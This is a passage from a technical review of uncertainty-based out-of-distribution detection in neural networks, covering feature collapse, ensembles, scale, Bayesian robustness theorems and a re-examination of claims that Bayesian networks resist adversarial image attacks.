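All three versions have the same labels, number of examples and ambient dimension. One would train the same ensemble on each, with little or no weight decay, then move test points along the third coordinate, well beyond the range of the training data. If co-dimension matters, the ensemble should detect the moved points in the first two versions and miss them in the third. If the linear span matters, it should detect them only in the first. The squared coordinates might make the classes easier to separate, so one would also try other curved functions, scaled to have the same variance as the random numbers.

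Pope and colleagues have already made most of what a version with images would need. They generated pictures of two dog breeds at a fixed image size, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers vary, and then changed the image size while letting 128 vary. Networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when more input numbers varied, but image size had little effect. The researchers measured errors only on familiar kinds of images. Training ensembles on the same pictures and testing them on a third breed would show whether the number of varying inputs or the image size affects detection. However, the researchers enlarged the images by copying pixels, which makes some neighbouring pixels exactly equal. This adds flat directions along with co-dimension, so separating the two would require a different way of enlarging the images.

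## How well does uncertainty detect unusual inputs on realistic tasks, and does scale help?

A dataset's dimension is a poor guide to whether a network will flag unusual inputs. Li and colleagues give a more general reason why detection fails. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the listed labels is correct, while detection requires knowing whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about a familiar input, like the scrawled digit, or confident about an unusual one, like the aeroplane. They looked for both kinds of mismatch in photographs and text, then tested whether larger models, more data or examples of unusual inputs would solve the problem.

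### Ambiguous familiar images and clear unfamiliar ones

In one experiment, a small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10 was then given pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks, so a confidence threshold that accepts the trucks also accepts the dogs.

In another experiment, an 18-layer residual network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. This distance is measured between features and is not an uncertainty score, but feature collapse also affects the network's uncertainty because the logits depend on the same features.

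ImageNet is the opposite case, because many of its photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select images with more than one valid label, and found that networks were much more uncertain about these than about other familiar images. When they used uncertainty to distinguish these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual thousand, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

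They also tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned for ImageNet on three sets of OOD images. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% with the highest softmax probability as the score, and above 60% with the highest logit, the entropy or the energy score, so most of the OOD images passed as normal.

These 14 were single networks, so the figures are for simple scores, not for disagreement between ensemble members. The distinction matters most for ambiguous images, where mutual information can stay low, as it did in the one-dimensional experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues. Ambiguity is therefore a weaker objection to mutual information than to entropy. The dogs that look like trucks are harder for both. Mutual information could flag them only if separately trained networks disagreed about them, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

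The same four scores did even worse on text. BART, a language model, was trained on the Multi-NLI collection to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its accuracy was 96.3%. On SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions, FPR@95 was between 95% and 96%, about the same as for a random score. On QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia, FPR@95 was 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, but above 92% according to its text. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change between them is a covariate shift, and BART might classify many of the SNLI pairs correctly. Chatbots present a further difficulty because they write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Gillis and Trappenberg treat uncertainty in large language models as an emerging, adjacent field.

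### How much information do the features contain?

A detector can fail because the network's features don't distinguish unusual images, or because the detector uses the features badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle indicates how much better a detector could do with the same features.

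They compared the oracle with two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. One used all the features, and the other used only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components of the familiar and OOD features together, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. If the AUROC were 0.70 with all the features, 0.82 with the best components and 0.90 for the oracle, they would attribute 0.10 of the error to indistinguishable features, 0.12 to irrelevant features and 0.08 to other causes.

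Choosing the best components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks (two residual networks and two vision transformers). For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best choice depended on the OOD images, so a designer who doesn't know what unusual inputs to expect can't make it in advance. In one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures, a set of close-up patterns, and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

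The oracle's remaining error is a good estimate of what is missing from the features, but not a strict limit, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this error irreducible, meaning that no method could remove it without changing the features. If the familiar features formed a small ball and the OOD features a shell around it, a linear classifier would do little better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

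### Larger networks and more pre-training data

That error shrinks slowly with scale. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks of different sizes. The largest was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large collection of internet images. Even with this network's features, the oracle, a classifier trained on examples of the OOD images, had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC below 0.95). The best practical detector did worse than the oracle for every network.

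The table gives FPR@95 for four of the networks in the larger comparison.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax probability | ImageNet-OOD, highest logit | Textures, softmax probability | Textures, highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

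Scale may help, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. With the highest logit as the score, the last network accepts 45% of ImageNet-OOD images as normal, nearly half the share that the first accepts. The networks differ in architecture and pre-training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

Pre-training can also make a test easier than it looks. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for some networks without much change in accuracy. These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so they had already learned from the supposedly unfamiliar classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which researchers label one of the training classes as OOD but leave it in the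 data used to fit the detector. The reported score may then reflect this contamination and not the quality of the detector. Broader pre-training does leave fewer inputs that are unfamiliar to a network, but such a test doesn't measure how the network responds to the ones that remain.

### Training on examples of unusual inputs

Outlier exposure is a more direct approach. During training, the network also receives a set of outliers, for which the correct response is to give every class the same probability. With ℓ as the usual classification loss and *u* as equal probabilities for all classes, the network minimises

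*L* = E_in[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + α E_out[ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*)]

where α sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and photographs from other classes as outliers. Detection improved for most of the six OOD datasets, which included house numbers, textures and scenes. It didn't improve for MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers.

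Along with this improvement, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on three datasets with covariate shifts, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other sources. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images. A network trained to be unsure about a wide range of images can become unsure about a blurred truck that it would otherwise have recognised. These losses were measured with one architecture and one set of outliers, so other choices might reduce accuracy less.

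Another approach is to give the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Both approaches require the designer to anticipate roughly what the unusual inputs will look like.

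### Why larger models may disagree less

Kirsch raises a separate concern about scale, which is that disagreement itself may disappear. The argument begins with an ensemble of ensembles. Suppose that we train many networks, divide them into groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure disagreement only between the groups. If *I* is the group and *J* the network within it, the total disagreement splits into two parts:

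disagreement among all the networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches the average over all possible trained networks, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

For example, suppose two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and two others predict (0.01, 0.99). The mutual information across the four networks is 0.637 nats. If we pair each network with one of the opposite kind and average the predictions within each pair, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information between the pairs is zero. The individual networks still disagree as much as before. Predictive entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases because it depends only on the overall average.

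In a small regression problem with four training points, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and increased their size from 1 network to 64. The disagreement shrank, even far from the data. A larger test used 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images. Kirsch calls the networks ResNet-50s in a caption but Wide-ResNet-28-1s, a smaller design, in the text. Kirsch divided them into 24 groups of 1, 12 groups of 2, and so on, down to 2 groups of 12. Mutual information fell as the groups grew, and its AUROC slowly fell too. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

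This test exaggerates the effect because the number of groups fell as their size rose. Mutual information between *S* groups can't exceed ln *S*, which is 0.69 nats for two groups. With 24 groups, the ten classes set the limit instead, at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Some of the decline would therefore have occurred even if averaging had no effect.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble in this sense. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, which may hide differences between parts of the network, just as a group's average hides differences between its members. To test this, Kirsch reproduced an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath with fully connected networks on MNIST. Each ensemble had ten networks, and network width varied between ensembles. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, and mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing.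 However, the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly.

This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that widening the networks reduces mutual information from 0.01 to 0.001 nats for every digit, and from 0.3 to 0.1 for every picture of clothing. The gap shrinks by about two thirds, but all the clothing still scores higher than all the digits. A detector with a threshold of 0.15, chosen for the narrower networks, would miss all the clothing, but lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make it work as well as before. On MNIST, the collapse changed the scale of the scores without spoiling their order. This doesn't hold in general, since Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant loss of detection on CIFAR-10.

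Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by searching within a single wide MNIST network for ten sets of weights that differ as much as possible but each still classify the digits well. These ten smaller networks had nearly as much mutual information as a separately trained ensemble, but their predictive entropy detected clothing images less well than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with hidden ensembles inside wide networks but don't prove that these ensembles cause the collapse.

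The paper also connects the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, under suitable conditions, every random start leads to the same trained function. One of these conditions is easy to overlook. For squared-error training that runs until it fits the data exactly, the theory gives

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ (*y* − *f*₀(*X*))

where *f*₀ is the network's random function before training, *X* and *y* are the training inputs and targets, and *K* is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. On the training inputs, the second term cancels the random function. For an input with little similarity to any of them, the second term is close to zero and *f*₀(*x*) remains. Infinitely wide networks can therefore still disagree far from the data, unless their outputs were almost zero before training.

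### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with enough data?

Li and colleagues give another argument against using epistemic uncertainty for detection. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears. Unusual inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies them. The premise about unlimited data is standard, and Gillis and Trappenberg also state it in their survey.

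However, the premise requires the data to contain information about every weight that matters. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior for some first-layer weights equals the prior when the data don't vary in the corresponding direction, however many examples there are. The formula for Bayesian linear regression shows how quickly uncertainty shrinks in other directions. The table gives the posterior variance of a weight when the prior and noise variances are both 1.

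| Training examples | Data vary with standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.001 | No variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 50 million | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 50 billion | 0.000000002 | 0.00002 | 1 |

Given enough examples, Li and colleagues are right about any direction in which the data vary, however slightly, but not about directions in which the data never vary. Directions with no variation are rare in photographs because camera noise affects every pixel, so the exception may be small with unlimited data. But real datasets are finite, so uncertainty can remain in directions with very little variation.

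Training data can vary in every direction and still leave some of a flexible model's behaviour undetermined. If all the training inputs lie on the circle *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1, adding *c*(*x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1) to a function leaves its values on the circle unchanged but shifts its value at the centre by −*c*, so more points on the circle will never determine *c*. Whether a real network is undetermined in this way depends on its architecture and training.

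To support their claim, Li and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation. They trained a Bayesian linear layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an 18-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary MAP layer.

This experiment probably doesn't test the exception. A network of this design has 512 features, and a few thousand varied photographs will usually produce some variation in every direction of that space. The posterior of a linear layer then contracts in all directions, as the theory predicts. The earlier layers were frozen, so the experiment also excluded uncertainty about their weights. It shows that epistemic uncertainty collapses within the span of the features, but not what happens outside it. This is an inference from the lemma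 and the published set-up, since Li and colleagues don't discuss unvarying directions or report how many the features had. One could check it by counting the unvarying directions and measuring how far the OOD images depart along them.

Even if the inference is correct, it supports only part of the case for epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty that remains in a direction where the training data don't vary can flag an input that departs from the data in that direction. It can't flag a dog whose features fall among those of the trucks, because more data would make every member of an ensemble agree there.

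### Can familiar data ever be enough?

A detector could ignore the labels and learn how familiar inputs are distributed. Li and colleagues argue that this also answers the wrong question, and give an example in one dimension. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar density flags inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A very bad model, with its mean far to the left, rates inputs as more unusual the further right they are, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. They also found that distorting a Gaussian model of ImageNet features made it fit familiar images worse but steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

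The example depends on the OOD inputs being on the right. If their mean were −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the good model's would still be 0.855. The best detector does depend on what the unusual inputs are, as Li and colleagues say, but a good density model may still be the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what they will be.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out when it is possible to learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. Detection can be learned if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar inputs as the number of examples grows. A lack of overlap between familiar and OOD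 inputs isn't enough by itself, because any finite set of examples is consistent with many different boundaries.

The number of examples it needs can be enormous. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ in each of *d* directions takes very roughly 10ᵈ examples, which is 100 when *d* is 2 and ten trillion when *d* is 13, the nearest-neighbour estimate of MNIST's intrinsic dimension. This calculation isn't from the paper, but it shows one way intrinsic dimension should matter. If the familiar data lie on a surface, the count depends on the surface's dimension, not the number of pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and OOD inputs in a network's feature space. Their theorem concerns what is learnable in principle, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained only on labels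 will have features with this gap.

### Ensembles and simple scores on near and far images

Standard benchmarks show the difference between near and far OOD images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended OpenOOD, one of the most widely used benchmarks, to large collections such as ImageNet. The table gives FPR@95 for four simple scores on networks trained on a subset of ImageNet, taken from the OpenOOD results in *RankOOD* (2025). SSB-hard and NINCO are the near-OOD sets, and the far average also includes a third set, OpenImage-O.

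| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Near average | iNaturalist | Textures | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 66.0% | 43.7% | 54.8% | 26.5% | 44.6% | 35.4% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 66.4% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% | 43.6% | 34.0% |
| ODIN | 73.5% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 22.4% | 43.0% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.7% | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.5% | 58.2% | 61.7% |

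ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. Every score does worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images, and the simplest one is hard to beat. The Mahalanobis distance, which did well on CIFAR-10 in some earlier comparisons, comes last here on both kinds of image.

Ensembles detect far-OOD images better than a single network does. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, using 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet and averaging the AUROC over iNaturalist and Textures. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network, as did CreRL, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Evidential models, in which one network predicts a distribution over the class probabilities, were among the worst. The ensembles' advantage was smaller when the task was to reject the familiar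 images most likely to be misclassified, where the single network was highly competitive.

The ensembles' disagreement was still informative on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. This is the best practical evidence against the claim that epistemic uncertainty vanishes. However, an ensemble uses several times as much computation as the single network it outperforms, so a fairer comparison would be with one larger network that uses the same amount.

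The ensemble's advantage is less certain for near-OOD images. The five-network ensemble in Quint's comparison also did worse on these than on far-OOD images. In the small-network experiment by Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, a full ensemble did better than the highest softmax probability on left-out classes but worse than it on house numbers. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compared two other Bayesian methods, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, with energy and Mahalanobis scores and with their own single-pass method. They report an AUROC of 0.802 for their method, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 86.4%, about ten percentage points below the residual networks that Mukhoti and colleagues used, so their ranking may not hold for stronger networks.

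Defenders of epistemic uncertainty don't claim that it measures unfamiliarity directly. Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because they consider an input from an unseen distribution a typical case of ignorance. Kirsch points out that mutual information can also help choose which data to label next, which doesn't require it to catch every unusual input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the criticism by Li and colleagues but, like *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, finds mutual information the best epistemic measure on CIFAR-10. It adds that this result may depend on the kind of shift and the test procedure.

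These replies are compatible with much of the criticism. If every network consistent with the training data would confidently classify a certain dog as a truck, an ensemble's low epistemic uncertainty about that dog may be correct, but the ensemble still fails to detect the dog as an unusual input.

### Choosing a detector from the geometry of the features

The best score also changes with the network. Krumpl and colleagues found that no detector was best for all 56 versions of the same architecture. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a property of the trained network that would predict which detectors work. They used CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar images. These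 groups depend on the familiar data, so house numbers counted as mid for networks trained on CIFAR but as far for those trained on Tiny ImageNet.

For convolutional networks, scores that measure the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images. Scores that also use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images got farther from the training data. For vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly a low-dimensional model of familiar features reconstructed an input's features.

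The property they used is neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to bunch the features of each class tightly around their mean and to space the class means evenly. One of their eight measures is

tr(**Σ**_W **Σ**_B⁺) / *C*

where **Σ**_W is the covariance of the features within classes, **Σ**_B is the covariance of the class means, **Σ**_B⁺ is its pseudoinverse and *C* is the number of classes. A small value means tight, well-separated clusters. Networks with similar values on the eight measures also tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

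They then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of detectors from these eight numbers, without any OOD data from the new network. They fitted it to one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. But they scored each shortlist by its best member, which a user couldn't identify without OOD examples, so the practical gain is probably smaller. Their results suggest that the geometry of a network's features can help to choose a simple score. They didn't test ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so the results don't show whether geometry also predicts when an ensemble's members will disagree.

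## Can uncertainty reveal an adversarial input?

A network is adversarially robust if its averaged prediction stays correct after an adversarial change to the input. Detecting the changed input is a separate problem, which requires the uncertainty to rise enough for a threshold to flag it.

Suppose that all five members of an ensemble confidently classify a picture correctly, and an attacker then alters it. If two members confidently switch to the same wrong class, the average prediction is still correct, and the mutual information of 0.67 nats can reveal the attack. If four switch, the average prediction is wrong, so the ensemble is not robust to the attack, but the mutual information is still 0.50 nats and can reveal it. If all five switch, the prediction is also wrong, and the mutual information is zero, so it cannot reveal the attack.

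### Gradients that cancel

Many attacks, including the one in the 2022 comparison, follow the gradient of the loss, so they have no direction to follow when the gradient is zero. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which averaging over the posterior makes the gradient zero.

The first part of their argument applies to any network whose loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold. A step along the manifold leaves the loss at zero, so any gradient must point off the manifold. If the data fill the space around an input, there is no such direction, and a small enough step can't raise the loss. The network can therefore be vulnerable only where the co-dimension is above zero, meaning the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. Even there, it may be robust at many points.

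The second part is that averaging over networks cancels their off-manifold gradients. The data determine a network's outputs on the manifold but not how they change off it. Carbone and colleagues showed that for a network with an off-manifold gradient **v**, another set of weights gives the same outputs on the manifold but the gradient −**v**. Both fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel in the average. The argument assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent any function it needs, and an average over the true posterior.

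The existence of an opposite for every network doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally common. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, an extended version of the work, describe the cancellation as a conjecture in the original and prove it when the manifold is a flat subspace. Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

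*f̄*(*x*) = Σₙ *a*ₙ *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

For a fully connected network, the similarity *K* depends only on the products *x*·*x*, *x*·*x*ₙ and *x*ₙ·*x*ₙ. Let **v** be a direction at right angles to the subspace, so that **v**·*x* = 0 for every *x* in it. As *x* starts to move in the direction **v**, *x*·*x*ₙ changes at the rate **v**·*x*ₙ and *x*·*x* at the rate 2**v**·*x*. Both rates are zero, so the similarities and the average all have zero slope in this direction.

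This version holds for any number of training examples. It concerns the gradient of the network's output, which is more informative than the gradient of the loss. A smooth, non-negative loss is at its minimum wherever it is zero, so its gradient there is zero in every direction, even for a single network.

For this kind of similarity, the subspace has to pass through the origin, since **v**·*x*ₙ would otherwise be a nonzero constant. On a curved manifold, the direction at right angles to the data changes from point to point, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately if only nearby training inputs influence a prediction, but they don't prove this. The proof depends on flatness as well as co-dimension, as it does for the unconstrained first-layer weights.

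### Small steps and large steps

The same random weights explain both the theorem and a result that seems to contradict it, from Izmailov and colleagues, whose Bayesian networks lost accuracy when noise moved images off their subspace. The data don't constrain a network's slope in the off-manifold direction, so each network drawn from the posterior has a random slope there. These slopes average zero, but Bortolussi and colleagues stress that their variance is generally not zero. If an input moves a short distance *t* off the manifold, each network's output changes by about *t* times its own slope. The average change is therefore close to zero, while the spread between networks grows in proportion to *t*.

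The earlier classifier with logit 4*x*₁ + *wx*₂ illustrates this. Its three members have *w* = −1, 0 and 1, so their slopes along *x*₂ average zero. The table shows what happens to a class 1 input at *x*₁ = 1 as it moves off the line.

| Distance off the line | Probability of class 1, member with *w* = −1 | Average probability | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |
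| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.750 | 0.34 |

A step of 0.5 hardly changes the average prediction and causes little disagreement among the members. A step of 5 makes one member's prediction wrong and causes enough disagreement to flag the input. The average prediction stays correct in this linear example, but in a ReLU network a large step can upset the balance between members and make the average wrong, as the earlier example showed.

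Izmailov and colleagues note that adversarial changes are generally much smaller than covariate shifts. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8. In one test, they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, which has a norm of about 84, although the two groups may have scaled their pixels differently.

So a small step in an unconstrained direction is harmless and invisible, while a large one may be harmful but is visible. Changes that are both harmful and invisible threaten a detector, and the theorem doesn't rule them out because it covers only the slope at points exactly on the manifold, in directions off it.

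### Experiments that seemed to confirm the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on a regression task whose inputs lie on the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. For networks with 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 with ordinary training. The slope along the line was above 1 in every case. The variance of the off-line slope stayed above zero, as expected. This is good evidence for the cancellation because the data satisfy the theorem's flatness assumption exactly.

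The half-moons experiment is weaker evidence. Carbone and colleagues trained many HMC networks on this dataset and found that the average gradient of the loss shrank as they added hidden units and training points. But the extended theorem doesn't apply to the half moons, because they have no flat direction. Larger networks and more training data may also have shrunk the gradient by reducing the loss itself, without any cancellation.

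Carbone and colleagues tested 500 MNIST images, letting each pixel change by at most 0.1. The HMC network classified 96.0% correctly after a single-step gradient attack and 97.0% after a multi-step one. Random changes of the same size reduced its accuracy to 85.0%. They took this as a sign that the gradients these attacks rely on had vanished. The worst change within a limit does at least as much damage as a random one, so the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack could not have been much above 85%. On Fashion-MNIST, random changes also did more damage than either attack, for both HMC and variational inference.

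The extended paper reports lower figures for networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the share of images on which the many-step attack failed when it could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Training | MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images | MNIST, attack failed | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images | Fashion-MNIST, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
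| Ordinary (SGD) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

This order fits the theory, since variational inference captures less of the posterior's spread than HMC does. The HMC networks were also the least accurate on unaltered images. On MNIST, they were seven percentage points less accurate than networks trained in the ordinary way.

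### What a re-examination found

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist attack. They found that in the code for the MNIST experiments, very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for a large share of the images. The code also applied the softmax twice and averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. The table compares the accuracies reported in 2020 with those Feng and colleagues obtained after correcting the errors.

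| MNIST network | One step, reported | One step, corrected | Many steps, reported | Many steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

At least some of the vanishing gradients were therefore a numerical artifact, not the cancellation the theorem describes. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the behaviour of real networks, but not that it holds in its infinite limit. Their comparison uses the 2020 figures, so it doesn't directly test the 86.4% in the extended paper.

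Feng and colleagues also trained new networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the many-step attack reduced the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network with the same architecture from 99.3% to 1.1%. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times the limit Carbone and colleagues used and well beyond the small steps the theorem covers. However, Feng and colleagues found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks under smaller changes either.

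To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of unaltered and adversarial images and had each model reject the images with the highest predictive entropy. They measured accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. The average is about 84% if the model rejects all the adversarial images first, 50% if it rejects at random, and about 15% if it rejects all the unaltered images first. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5% for the extremes because it treats the accuracy curves as straight lines.) The attack in the table was designed only to cause wrong predictions, not to avoid detection.

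| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 47.7% | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| Variational inference | 35.3% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8% | 30.9% | 20.8% |

(Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights.) Most of these values are far below 50%, so the models were usually more certain about adversarial images than about unaltered ones. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so when the entropy is very low, the mutual information is too, and the sampled networks must nearly agree on the wrong class, as in the third case of the five-member example.

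HMC on MNIST is an exception that the paper's summary omits. It detected adversarial images better than chance, at 63.2%, and still reached 60.2% when the attack also targeted the uncertainty. This is consistent with the idea that a more accurate posterior approximation keeps more spread in unconstrained directions, but the advantage disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would do better.

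They also re-examined the experiment on cat and dog photographs in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, which had suggested that dropout's epistemic uncertainty could help reveal attacks. After they corrected errors in the code, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over predictive entropy. The experiment therefore no longer supports the recommendation to prefer mutual information for detecting attacks.

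### Attackers who know about the detector

Attacks are harder to detect when the attacker knows about the detector. Feng and colleagues report that an early detector based on dropout uncertainty failed once other researchers designed attacks to evade it, as did most detection schemes of the time. They also cite a proof that a reliable detector could in principle be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. We should therefore be as skeptical of claims to detect attacks as we are of claims to withstand them.

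An attacker can also disrupt OOD detection. When Feng and colleagues slightly altered OOD images, the models they tested tended to accept them and reject familiar images instead. On the same 15-to-84 scale, HMC's score on MNIST fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, and the other three methods' scores fell to between 15% and 20%.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found that small changes to an input can raise or lower a network's uncertainty. They trained a variational network with two layers of ten units on MNIST digits and used letters as the OOD images. Raising the uncertainty of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, but either change could nearly erase the difference in uncertainty between them. An attacker could also raise uncertainty to flood the people who review flagged inputs with false alarms. The network is far too small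 to show how large these effects would be in a modern one.

Feng and colleagues conclude that only adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, has held up as a defence. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies this to Bayesian networks by training variational networks on simulated attacks, including a mixture of several types. It evaluates both accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer. This method trains for robustness directly instead of relying on averaging to provide it.

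### Changes that stay on the manifold

One reason to hope that uncertainty will reveal attacks is the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where a network extrapolates without constraint from the training data. Adversarial inputs on the manifold are harder to detect from disagreement between members, because the training data constrain all the members there in the same way. In the classifier with logit 4*x*₁ + *wx*₂, moving an input from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0) lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.982 to 0.119 in all three members. If a person would still assign the input to class 1, every member is wrong, but the mutual information is zero because they all agree.

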